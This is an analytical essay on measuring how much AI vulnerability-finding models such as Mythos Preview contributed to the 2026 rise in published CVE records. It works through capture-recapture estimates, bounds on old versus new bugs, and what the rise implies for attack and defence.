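Cloudflare's experience suggests that the tools and staff mattered. Its engineers built a harness that ran about fifty searches at once, each for one kind of attack in one part of the code, and then had a separate agent try to disprove every finding. Other leading models in the same harness found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs", but Mythos Preview was much better at combining several minor bugs into a working attack and at proving that a bug was real. Since May, Anthropic has offered the partners' tools to some customers who have only public models.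 Comparing those customers with Glasswing partners could help isolate the model's effect if the two groups put in similar effort.

The two groups also differed in their access to AI tools other than Mythos Preview. Firms with access to Mythos Preview could also use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as the Glasswing launch, while Chinese firms could not. On a test of writing exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, the strongest domestic model available to Chinese firms, scored 21.4. The comparison with Chinese firms therefore estimates the combined effect of Mythos Preview and any other American models that firms with access to it adopted after March, beyond what Chinese models could do.

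### Why this is not AI's share of the worldwide rise

Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, or about 800 with the Poisson model. From April to September 2026, issuers worldwide published about 9,500 records a month, about 5,600 more than the 2025 average. Access at these firms would account for roughly 8% to 14% of the rise.

AI's total contribution could be far larger, because the calculation leaves out the vulnerabilities AI found at every other firm and project. These include Oracle, whose disclosures grew faster than those of any firm in the group with access. The calculation also removes any effect of AI that both groups shared. If public models had doubled disclosures at every firm in April, the month term in Mosk's equation would have absorbed the whole increase, and β would be zero.

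The estimate leaves out flaws that AI found but the firms would have found that month by other means, so it differs from AI's accounting share at these firms. The result applies to large vendors with big codebases and experienced security teams. A small plugin developer with the same model might find fewer flaws, or might lack the staff to check and fix them.

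## Estimating what people would have found without AI

Mosk's study estimates AI's effect by comparing whole firms, but we can also consider each flaw separately. An AI discovery adds to the year's total only if nobody else would have found the flaw that year.

Estimating AI's causal effect requires knowing what share of its discoveries people would have made without it. The best clue is how often independent searchers find the same flaws.

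### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for software flaws. Suppose an AI system finds n₁ flaws in a program, and people working separately find n₂, with m in common. If people are equally likely to find every flaw, the share of AI's finds that they also make, m/n₁, should be close to the share they find of all N findable flaws, n₂/N. Solving for N gives

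N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If AI finds 60 flaws and people find 40, with 12 in common, people found 20% of the flaws that AI found. Their 40 finds should then be about 20% of all the flaws, which gives an estimated total of 200 (60 × 40 / 12). The two searches found 88 different flaws, so about 112 would remain. With so few matches, chance can change the estimate a lot. The estimated total would have been 300 with 8 matches and 150 with 16.

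The formula assumes that a flaw AI has found is neither easier nor harder for people to find than any other. This table adds two invented cases in which that assumption fails:

| | True total | Found by AI | Found by people | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 200 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |
| Both favour the same easy flaws | 400 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 96 |
| They look in different places | 200 | 60 | 40 | 4 | 600 |

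In the case with easy flaws, 50 of the 400 are easy. AI finds 40 of those and people find 30, so both find about 24 of them, plus perhaps one of the hard ones. The estimate is far too low because it mostly reflects the easy flaws. In the case with different places, half of the flaws are in code that reads files and half are in login code. AI finds 54 in the file code and 6 in the login code, while people find 4 in the file code and 36 in the login code. Both find only about four of the same flaws, so the estimate is three times too high. Real searches probably have both problems, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

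AI's causal effect is easier to estimate than the total number of flaws. With independent searches, people alone would have found 40 flaws and the two searches together found 88, so AI added 48. In the other two cases, AI added 35 and 56. Those counts are right even though the estimated totals are wrong, because the counts depend only on what each search found.

But they do require a record of what people find when AI is not searching the same code, which public data rarely provide. Once AI has reported a flaw and the maintainers have fixed it, a person who would have found it a few months later can no longer find it in the current version. Public records therefore show less overlap between AI's findings and people's than two separate searches would, which makes AI's causal effect look too large. Mosk reports that outside researchers moved away from the code that Mythos Preview covered, which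 would add to this error.

### Rediscovery before AI

Older data on rediscovery come from a time when nearly all searchers were people, often using fuzzers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined flaws that a private group had kept secret. Lbath and colleagues cite its estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of such flaws each year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports a much higher rate, with 15% to 20% of flaws in its data having at least two independent finders within a year.

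The two studies measured different things. RAND could count a rediscovery only if someone else made the flaw public, so it missed flaws that another group found and kept secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris used bug reports for software such as Chrome and Android, where a second report counts even if it never becomes public. Many people search those products, partly for bounties, and they tend to find the same easy flaws. A group that keeps flaws for its own use has good reason to prefer ones that others are unlikely to find.

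If these rates also applied to AI's finds, other people would have found about 6 of every 100 within a year on RAND's figure, or 15 to 20 on the higher one. AI would then have added 80 to 94 discoveries to that year's total. The number falls over a longer period. With a constant yearly rate r, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within t years is

1 − (1 − r)^t.

At 5.7% a year, people would find 25 of the 100 flaws within five years and 44 within ten.

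Neither rate was measured on AI's finds, though, and the true rate for those could be higher or lower than both. It would be lower if AI finds some flaws that people wouldn't notice, since people had already found every flaw in both samples at least once. But many more people were searching in 2026 than in 2017, which would make it higher. One of the twelve OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's system found had a second finder within 33 days, but one match is too few to distinguish between these rates.

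### Collisions in 2026

The best-documented case in 2026 of several parties finding the same flaw concerns PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, can let an attacker take over a web server. Lbath and colleagues note that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks.

The finders' own dates are even closer together. OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) reports that Ryan Austin of the security firm Calif found several possible attacks on 1 August and told PHP about the first flaw on 11 August. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found that flaw on 19 August and reported it five days later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) states that OpenAI's researchers identified it on 11 August. It also states that Wiz found an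 additional flaw, whereas OKDIARIO reports that Wiz independently found the same ones.

Someone else may also have found the flaws. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon's report of an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the flaws became public. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of them. The source could have been a leak or another independent discovery, and only an independent discovery would count as overlap.

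Capture-recapture requires independent searches, but the three parties shared tools, and two of them shared a programme. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used the same model alongside Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif was also working in an OpenAI programme that gives researchers access to its models for searching open-source software.

Overlap between AI users' findings is very weak evidence of what people would have found without AI. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, and one model reliably finds only the same ten. If two companies run it, both report those ten. The formula then estimates a total of 10 × 10 / 10 = 10 flaws, and the rediscovery rate is 100%. Both results would be the same whether people without AI would have found all ten flaws or none. Using two different models helps only if they tend to miss different flaws.

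For PHP, unusually, there is also evidence of what people found without these models. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the history of one of the two flaws goes back to an outside audit in 2024. PHP's developers knew of no way to use it to run code on a server and could not agree on a fix, so work repeatedly stalled. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik as saying no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one".

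People had noticed the underlying problem two years earlier but apparently had not shown how serious it was, so whether they "would have found" this flaw without AI depends on what counts as finding it. The flaw received its CVE identifier only in 2026, so AI probably caused the record to appear when it did, although it did not make the first discovery. The AI-assisted work also relied on human knowledge. Security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that a person had decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004 (*The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*).

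Software vendors see many more collisions than the public does, because outsiders report flaws that the vendors' own staff have already found. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum said they had noticed more duplicate findings. A vendor that recorded who found each flaw, when, and with what tool could calculate the overlap between its own AI searches and outside reports by people. The forum's notes don't include these counts, and many outside reporters now use AI too.

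Traditional disclosure rules are based on the assumption that different people rarely find the same bug independently. A finder who gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw is relying on nobody else finding and using it in that time. At RAND's rate, the chance that someone else finds it within 90 days is only about 1.4%. The Linux kernel's rule departs from this assumption by treating bugs found with a language model as already public. This makes sense if anyone with a similar model could soon find the same bug. But the rule is a policy, not a measurement of how often that happens, and it mainly concerns what other AI users would find.

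### A matched test

A cleaner test would give people and AI the same frozen copy of a program, the same deadline and the same budget, and let them search separately. Nobody would fix or publish anything until both had finished. Reviewers who did not know which side had sent each report would then decide which flaws were real, match the duplicates, and count the flaws found only by AI, only by people, and by both.

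Several details would affect the result:

- **Tools:** People could use fuzzers and debuggers but no language models. A third group could use both, since many researchers now work that way.
- **Budget:** An AI system can run hundreds of copies at once, so equal time does not mean equal effort. One option is to spend the same amount on wages as on computing.
- **Choice of software:** The programs should be a random sample. If the organisers chose only old C libraries, the result might not apply to web applications.
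- **Prior knowledge:** The flaws should be unknown when the test starts. Otherwise, the model may have read about them in its training data.
- **More than one human team:** Two teams of people will also miss many of each other's finds. If they overlap with each other as little as they do with AI, a small overlap with AI does not show that it finds a different kind of flaw.

Using several human teams would also help estimate what the whole world would have found without AI. Suppose one team finds 12 of the 60 flaws that AI found. If every team independently has a 20% chance of finding each flaw, five teams would find about 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of them, or 40. But if every team can easily find those 12 and no human team can find the other 48, five teams would still find only 12. AI's contribution would be about 20 flaws in the first case and 48 in the second, and a test with one team could not distinguish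 the two cases.

### The closest existing evidence

Some of the strongest evidence that AI finds what people miss comes from code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Lbath and colleagues conclude that Claude Mythos Preview reached expert-level accuracy on such code by May 2026, when outside firms had confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings. People had plenty of time to find many of these flaws and had not reported them, so many would likely have survived at least another year.

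This is not a matched test, however, because people searched first and maintainers had already fixed the flaws that people reported. AI could find only what was left, so the overlap is close to zero even if AI would have found every earlier flaw. The 90.6% is the share of reports that were correct, and does not measure how many flaws the model missed.

Calling code "examined for years" can also overstate how hard people have looked at it recently. Calif describes a 21-year-old flaw that people and AI found together in PHP's unserialize(), a function that turns stored text back into data. Researchers had been finding bugs in that function for two decades. But in August 2017 the PHP project stopped treating memory corruption in it as a security issue, so such bugs no longer received CVE identifiers. People then had less reason to search the function, and some may have found bugs that never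 entered the vulnerability records.

PHP's 2024 audit gives a rough human comparison for the AI-assisted search of 2026. The security firm Quarkslab spent almost two months on it, according to OSTIF's *php audit complete*. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 27 issues, of which 17 had security implications and four received CVE identifiers. In 2026, Calif reported its first flaw 12 days after joining OpenAI's programme, and Wiz claimed that one researcher had done in a week what would take a large team months. But the audit's budget limited it to the most critical parts of PHP, and the later searchers worked on a newer version that presumably no longer had some of the flaws. They could also build on the audit's findings.

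Bug bounty platforms come closer to a simultaneous search, because people and AI look at the same targets. XBOW, an AI system that searches for flaws in web applications, competed on HackerOne in 2025. Lbath and colleagues report that the companies running the programmes judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine, or about 640. *The road to top 1* (2025), XBOW's own account, lists 208 reports as duplicates. If the 640 genuine reports include all of these duplicates, someone else already knew of about a third of the real flaws XBOW reported.

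That is higher than the older rediscovery rates, but the comparison is loose. A duplicate may match a report from years earlier, so duplicates do not show what people would have found in the same few months. Some of the other reporters may have used AI. Flaws in a company's own website rarely receive CVE records, so the overlap for published vulnerabilities could be quite different.

DARPA, a US military research agency, controlled the conditions much better in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Competing AI systems searched the same open-source projects under the same rules. The organisers had added flaws to the code and knew how many they had planted, so they did not need to estimate that total by capture-recapture. In the final, the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

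No human team searched the same code in the challenge, so its results can't show what people would have missed. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The 18 real flaws are better evidence of discovery, but the organisers could not know how many others the systems missed.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, not per confirmed flaw, and a task could produce no valid finding or several. By June 2026, the security company RunSybil had reported reproducing top results from the challenge for $600 with publicly available models, though its engineers had the advantage of knowing which methods had worked.

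A fair cost per finding has to include the cost of checking reports:

cost per confirmed flaw = (search cost + checking cost) / confirmed flaws.

For example, suppose $2,000 of computing produces 20 reports, of which five are real. The search alone costs $400 per real flaw. If checking each report takes $150 of staff time, the full cost rises to $1,000 per real flaw.

Published figures rarely include all of this. Finding the 1998 OpenBSD flaw cost at most $20,000 in computing, or less if the same runs also found other flaws. GNOME's bounty paid an average of about €2,600 per vulnerability, but that was a reward, not the cost of the researchers' time, and some of them probably used AI. The two programmes also looked for different flaws in different software. Costs change quickly too. Lbath and colleagues project that the cost of a validated finding using AI will eventually fall 4.7-fold a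 year, so a comparison from 2025 would already be badly out of date.

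## Combining the measurements into one estimate

An analyst who has corrected the AI labels and dated a sample of flaws knows roughly how many flaws AI found and how many flaws were old. Filling in the four-source table also requires knowing how many of the old flaws AI found. AI might have found mainly old flaws, or much the same mix as everyone else. The two totals limit the possible overlap but don't determine it.

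### What two shares imply about four sources

Let a be the share of flaws that AI found, o the share that are old, and x the share that are both. Clearly x can't be larger than a or o. It also has a minimum, because if AI found more flaws than there are new ones, the rest of its finds must be old. Therefore

max(0, a + o − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(a, o).

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. Suppose that AI found 60% of flaws and that 70% were old. Only 30% were new, so at least half of AI's finds must have been old, and x lies between 30% and 60%. The other three cells follow by subtraction:

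| | Smallest overlap | Age and finder unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, found by AI | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| Old, found by people | 40% | 28% | 10% |
| New, found by AI | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| New, found by people | 0% | 12% | 30% |

Only one number is unknown, so setting any one of the four cells determines the other three. The middle column assumes that old bugs make up the same share of what AI finds as of what people find, which is part of what the analyst wants to find out.

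The width of the range equals the smallest of a, o, 1 − a and 1 − o. The range is therefore narrow when AI found almost none or almost all of the flaws, and widest when both shares are near a half.

### The procedure

1. Choose the population and the cut-off date, and define both in the same way for each period. Even the total depends on the choice of data. Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 records for January to October 2026, while Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to 88,834.
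2. Remove recording changes, such as new identifiers for flaws that were already public.
3. Correct the AI label separately for each period, since finders may have become more or less likely to mention AI.
4. Date a random sample of the remaining flaws. Those that resist dating have to stay in the calculation. If 196 flaws in a sample of 400 are old, 84 are new and 120 have no date, the old share lies between 49% (196/400) and 79% (316/400).
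5. Fill the four cells for each period, and only then subtract the earlier period from the later one.
6. Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible inputs, and report the whole range.

If the cut-off between old and new bugs is a fixed date, the new-bug row grows simply because time passes. Setting the cut-off the same length of time before each period prevents this, but a bug from mid-2024 may then count as new in one period and old in the next.

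### An invented example, from two totals to four changes

The numbers in this example are invented. Issuers publish 10,500 records in year 1, of which 500 are backfill, and 27,000 in year 2, of which 2,000 are backfill. That leaves 10,000 flaws in year 1 and 25,000 in year 2.

AI systems are credited with 100 of the remaining flaws in year 1 (1%) and 2,000 in year 2 (8%). If one in five flaws found by AI is credited to AI, and no flaws found by humans are, then AI found 500 of the flaws in year 1 (5%) and 10,000 in year 2 (40%).

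The analyst then dates a random sample of 400 flaws from each year. In year 1, 240 are old (60%), which implies 6,000 old bugs in total. In year 2, 280 are old (70%), which implies 17,500.

For old bugs found by AI in year 2, the minimum is 40% + 70% − 100% = 10%, or 2,500, and the maximum is 40%, or 10,000. In year 1 the range is 0 to 500. The smallest possible change is the lowest later figure minus the highest earlier one, 2,500 − 500 = 2,000. The largest is 10,000 − 0 = 10,000. The same steps give the other rows:

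| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, found by AI | 0 to 500 | 2,500 to 10,000 | +2,000 to +10,000 |
| Old, found by people | 5,500 to 6,000 | 7,500 to 15,000 | +1,500 to +9,500 |
| New, found by AI | 0 to 500 | 0 to 7,500 | −500 to +7,500 |
| New, found by people | 3,500 to 4,000 | 0 to 7,500 | −4,000 to +4,000 |

The formula can be applied directly to the increase only if no source shrank. AI finds rose by 9,500 and old bugs by 11,500, which are 63% and 77% of the total rise of 15,000. Putting these shares into the formula gives a range of 6,000 to 9,500 for the rise in old bugs found by AI, much narrower than the correct range. But people may have found 4,000 new bugs in year 1 and none in year 2, in which case old bugs found by AI rose by only 2,000.

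The ranges are wide even though this analyst knows both shares exactly. The remedy is to learn the finder and the age of the same flaws. Suppose that the analyst also asks the finders of the 400 sampled flaws how they searched, and all of them answer honestly. In year 1, AI found 15 of the old bugs and 5 of the new ones. In year 2, it found 128 old and 32 new. Scaling the samples up gives single estimates:

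| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, found by AI | 375 | 8,000 | +7,625 |
| Old, found by people | 5,625 | 9,500 | +3,875 |
| New, found by AI | 125 | 2,000 | +1,875 |
| New, found by people | 3,875 | 5,500 | +1,625 |
| Total | 10,000 | 25,000 | +15,000 |

Sampling error still matters, but it is much smaller than the earlier range. The 95% interval for old bugs found by AI is 7,625 plus or minus about 1,200. The analyst can now say that this source contributed about half of the rise, and that all four sources grew.

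### Trying it on the 2026 data

The real data support only some of these steps. The number of records was about 50,100 higher in January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

| Input | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 39,638 and 89,749 records | When someone found each flaw |
| Recording changes | A rough figure of 10,900 for backfill at GitHub and VulnCheck, if it continued at its early-2026 pace | Issuers' own counts of backfill and of fixes they used to leave unrecorded |
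| AI share | 268 AI-named records in all of 2025 and 2,290 in January to October 2026 | The chance that an AI find carries a label |
| Old share | Ages for most Linux kernel records and 2% to 3% of others | A random sample of all software |
| Overlap | Small groups of flaws, such as the twelve in OpenSSL | Finder and age for the same random sample |

The missing label rate alone makes the answer very uncertain. AI-named records increased by somewhere between 2,022 and 2,290, depending on how many of the 268 came from the last two months of 2025. Dividing this increase by the chance of a label gives the rise in AI finds, if that chance was the same in both years and false labels were rare:

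| Chance that an AI find is labelled | Rise in AI finds | Share of the rise in records |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 to 4,600 | 8% to 9% |
| 20% | 10,100 to 11,500 | 20% to 23% |
| 10% | 20,200 to 22,900 | 40% to 46% |
| 5% | 40,400 to 45,800 | 81% to 91% |

The label rate for 2026 matters far more than the rate for 2025, because so few records named an AI system in 2025.

AI use is common in at least one bug bounty programme that tracks it, run by Wordfence, which pays for flaws in WordPress website software. Intel 471's *How much does Anthropic's Mythos change enterprise security* reports that AI-assisted submissions to Wordfence rose from 16% of the total in late November 2025 to about 66% in April 2026, while the number of submissions grew by 453%. For every 100 submissions at the start, there were about 553 at the end, so AI-assisted submissions rose from 16 to about 365 and the others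 from 84 to about 188.

These are submissions, which may be wrong, and "AI-assisted" is a broader category than AI-found. Still, when two thirds of one programme's reports involve AI, a worldwide share of 2.6% looks implausibly low. The figures also suggest that reports without AI more than doubled, unless many reporters used AI without saying so.

Now suppose that the label rate was 10% in both years and that all 268 of the earlier labels belong in the comparison. AI then found 2,680 flaws in the first period and 22,900 in the second. For the old share, the best available stand-in is the average lifetime of about four years from studies made before AI search. With a fixed cut-off of 1 January 2025, a constant chance of discovery each year would make about 90% of the flaws published in January to October 2025 old, and about 69% of those published in the same months of 2026. The bounds then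 give these changes:

| | Change in records |
|---|---|
| Old, found by AI | −2,700 to +22,900 |
| Old, found by people | +3,400 to +28,900 |
| New, found by AI | −2,700 to +22,900 |
| New, found by people | +1,000 to +26,500 |

Even after guessing both missing shares, an analyst can't tell whether AI's additional finds were nearly all old bugs or nearly all new ones. The extra year since the cut-off also accounts for the entire fall in the old share from 90% to 69%, and therefore for some of the growth in the new-bug rows.

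The table still includes backfill, which is probably mostly old bugs that people found. Removing 10,900 such records could turn the smallest possible increase in that row into a fall of about 7,500. Other plausible label rates and lifetimes would widen the range in every row further.

### Why the kernel cannot stand in for all software

It might seem better to take the old share from records with a known age than from an assumed lifetime. But the kernel supplies about a tenth of all records and at least about two thirds of the dated ones. Suppose that 80% of kernel flaws are old and 30% of all others are. The true share for all software is

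0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%,

while the dated records would show

(2/3) × 80% + (1/3) × 30% = 63%.

An analyst can correct the weights by giving the kernel its actual share of one tenth. This works only if the few dated flaws in other software resemble the undated ones, which is doubtful because most flaws in closed-source products are undated.

Without an assumption about the undated flaws, the data barely constrain the share of flaws that are old. In an invented case where every kernel flaw has a date but only 2.5% of the others do, about 88% of all records are undated and about 9% are dated old bugs. The old share could then be anywhere from 9%, if every undated flaw is new, to 96%, if every one is old.

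A random sample of 400 flaws from all software would give the share of old flaws to within about five percentage points, provided that closed-source vendors dated the flaws in their products. More kernel data would not help, because the ages of kernel flaws are good evidence only about the kernel. Until such a sample exists, an analyst could fill the four cells for the kernel alone with much more confidence than for all software.

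### When effort and tools multiply

The four sources add up to the total, so each has a definite share of it. Human effort and tool productivity do not have definite shares, because the number of finds is the hours of searching multiplied by the finds per hour.

Suppose that people find 100 flaws in a year. The hours of searching then double, and a better tool triples the number of finds per hour, so the total rises to 600. The credit for the 500 additional finds depends on which change comes first in the calculation:

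| | Credit to effort | Credit to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Effort first (100 → 200 → 600) | 100 | 400 |
| Tool first (100 → 300 → 600) | 300 | 200 |
| Average of the two orders | 200 | 300 |

More hours alone would have added 100 finds, and the better tool alone would have added 200. The other 200 exist only because both changes happened, and nothing about the search determines how to divide them between the two. Averaging over the two possible orders of the changes splits them equally. This method, known in game theory as the Shapley value, extends to more factors, although three factors already have six possible orders.

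Another reasonable convention is to take logarithms, as in the earlier calculation of records per finder. This attributes ln 2 / ln 6, or 39%, of the rise to effort, which is about 193 finds instead of 200. The two methods happen to give similar results here, but neither measures a true share.

The number of finds credited to the extra hours depends on the question. A company that bought the tool but kept its old hours would have missed 300 finds, while the extra hours without the tool would have added 100. Anyone reporting on the causes of the rise should state which question they are answering, or give both figures, and state whether the tool itself drew in the extra searchers.

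### Which record fields would help most

The estimate would narrow most if each record showed both who or what did the search and which release or code change first contained the flaw. Knowing the searcher would replace the guess about labels, and knowing the release or change would give the flaw's age. Having both would reveal the overlap that the bounds leave open. The date of the finder's report and a mark for backfilled flaws would help less, because they address smaller uncertainties.

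The CVE format already has fields for part of this information. Issuers can list a tool in the credits field, and Mosk describes another field for whether a flaw was found inside or outside the vendor. Issuers filled in that second field for only 24,875 of the 176,384 records in Mosk's data, or about 14%. Following the advice from Lbath and colleagues to name the tool therefore depends more on issuers using the existing format than on creating a new one.

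Some information about who reported a vulnerability is also lost between databases. *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records* (Syed, 2026) reports that GitHub collects credits and shows them on its advisory pages, but leaves them out of the records that other programs read. Syed also says that NVD drops credits even when issuers supply them, and planned to raise this with NIST, which runs the database.

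The Linux kernel developer Greg KH (2026) replied on the same mailing list, agreeing that credits are often missing because almost all the fields are optional, but complained of "talking to a bot". Mosk's figures fit the claim about GitHub even if a bot wrote the messages. Credits fetched from individual projects' advisories name a finder for 70.5% of the flaws they cover, compared with 6.2% in GitHub's general advisory database.

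GCVE, a separate system for identifying vulnerabilities, has the closest thing to a standard AI field. In June, GCVE (2026) published an optional extension that marks AI involvement as none, assisted, augmented or generated, and can also record the model used and the amount of human review. But these labels describe how the record's content was produced, so "none" could be correct for a flaw that a model found and a person wrote up unaided. A similar scale for how flaws are found would be much more useful here.

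The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which AI companies could issue identifiers for flaws they find in other people's software. It requires the companies to give the most usable information about affected versions, such as ranges of releases, which would help date the flaws. It does not require them to name the tool they used, although the issuer's name would often make clear that AI found the flaw.

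That clue would not cover some of the largest sources of new records. Companies in the pilot are not allowed to assign identifiers for products whose supplier issues its own, such as those of Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The pilot could also change what gets recorded, because every qualifying public disclosure should receive a record, however minor the flaw.

Larger changes to the format may take a long time. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum ranked the record format among the areas most in need of work, but they did not agree on broader changes, and some wanted stability because resources are limited. An optional field would also not solve the present problem, because vendors that say little about their use of AI could leave it empty.

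A survey could produce an estimate sooner. The CVE Program, or a researcher with the issuers' cooperation, could pick 400 records at random from each year and ask the issuers who or what did the search and which release first contained the flaw. If AI's share were 25%, a full response would measure it to within about four percentage points. Refusals would widen the range, so the survey should count those records as unknown instead of dropping them.

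## What each source implies about AI's effect on attack and defence

A tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so the rise in published vulnerabilities may indicate how dangerous AI has become, depending on which of the four sources grew. The rise could show that AI searches better than anything before it, or only that developers wrote more code or issuers kept fuller records.

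### Reading the rise source by source

Old bugs found by AI are the most direct evidence that search has improved, because earlier searchers had years to find the same flaws. But AI may have found them either because it can detect flaws that people and fuzzers miss or because it makes an ordinary search much cheaper. Suppose finding a flaw in a small library would take $50,000 of a specialist's time, and nobody was willing to pay that. If an AI tool finds the flaw for $500, the flaw had survived because of the cost of searching, and the tool may be no better than the specialist at finding flaws.

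Neglected open-source projects probably contain many flaws like that. The FFmpeg flaw from 2010 is better evidence of a new ability, because researchers had fuzzed that program heavily for years. Still, a person with enough time to read that part of the code might have noticed the flaw.

Cheaper search helps anyone with a small budget, from volunteer maintainers to minor criminal groups. If only one restricted model has an ability, only people with access to that model benefit until other models catch up. In 2026, catching up took a few months. Lbath and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners.

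A rise in old bugs found by people would not be evidence of a new AI ability, unless the finders used AI without saying so. It would mean that anyone who spent enough time looking, including attackers, could already have found the flaws. Likewise, if a government pays for more audits and the auditors find more flaws, attackers have gained no new tool.

A rise in new bugs points first to code production, but it can happen either because developers add more flaws or because someone finds them sooner. If AI finds them sooner, defenders benefit, because attackers have less time to use a flaw that lasts three months than one that lasts four years. If developers are adding more flaws, defenders are worse off even if AI has no skill at attacking. OpenClaw probably involved both. When people find the new bugs, the rise is not evidence that AI can find bugs, although AI may have written the faulty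 code.

Changes in how flaws are recorded don't show a change in anyone's ability to attack or defend. When VulnCheck gives an identifier to a flaw whose exploit has been public since 2017, attackers learn nothing new, though defenders may find the flaw easier to track. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* reports a similar caution from Google, which counted about 5,000 Linux kernel records between January 2025 and August 2026 but saw no attacks that used a kernel flaw before a fix existed.

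### Field counts and benchmark scores

Researchers can judge AI's ability by counting real discoveries or by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that every model attempts under similar conditions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares the two for Mythos Preview. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and finds that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

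But the index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. When the essay came out in June, the best models had nearly maxed out every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. Field counts help to fill this gap because they cover real flaws that nobody had listed in advance, and a maintainer or issuer usually had to accept each one. In April, the number of high- and critical-severity records at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above.

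Those counts can overstate a model's ability, because the number of discoveries also depends on spending. If a firm spends $10,000 on an older model and finds 10 flaws, then spends $500,000 on a newer one and finds 500, the newer model has found no more per dollar. Project Glasswing's partners received large usage credits, so some of the jump at these organisations may reflect a much larger search. Epoch AI also mentions a claim by AISLE that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it, so this is fairly weak evidence that older models would have made the same discoveries.

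Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear. Epoch thought the model's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. Both would raise the number of confirmed flaws, because people would spend less time checking each report.

Field counts can also make a model look too weak because they leave out flaws that are waiting for a fix. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), cloud providers also often repair AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE identifier. A small sample can mislead too. Mythos Preview found only one confirmed vulnerability in curl in the spring, and Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything Mythos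 Preview could find there. But curl's maintainers had confirmed dozens more by November, including five from a later Anthropic scan, so the spring result was weak evidence of how much AI could still find.

Benchmarks can also overstate or understate a model's abilities. A stronger model can look no better than its rivals when all of them score near the maximum. Some early comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had this problem, and others tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one the partners received. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin was undecided but objected that the benchmarks with less impressive results did not measure some of what mattered.

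Test scores can overstate an AI model's ability to attack when the test is easier than a real attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks. It found that Mythos Preview could break into systems with weak security, but it left tests on networks with active monitoring and live incident response for the future. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. It warns that such evaluations are an imperfect measure of real-world impact.

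*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* explains that Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos depends on whether older models could largely do the same things. If they could, attackers already had most of the ability, and the restriction protected defenders less than it seemed to.

### Will the rise pass?

If old bugs are a finite stock, discoveries should fall after AI has swept the existing code. Let S be the number of undiscovered flaws in released software, h the chance that someone finds a given flaw in a month, and I the number of flaws that new code adds each month. Monthly discoveries are

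D = h · S,

and the stock changes by I − D each month. As long as I and h stay constant, the stock moves towards the level at which D = I, whatever the value of h. A better search tool therefore raises discoveries only for a time. In the long run, the number of discoveries depends on how many flaws developers add.

Suppose that flaws last four years on average, that discoveries have been keeping pace with new flaws, and that a new tool makes every flaw four times as easy to find. After t months, discoveries are

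D = I · (1 + 3e^(−t/12)).

They start at four times their old level, then fall to 2.1 times after one year, 1.4 times after two and 1.15 times after three.

This result depends on the tool improving only once. If a better model arrives every few months, h keeps rising and discoveries can stay high for years even though the stock is shrinking. The result also depends on the average lifetime of about four years, which covers only flaws that someone eventually found. The others may be much harder to find. If undiscovered flaws would last 100 years on average even with the new tool, discoveries would still be above 90% of their peak ten years later.

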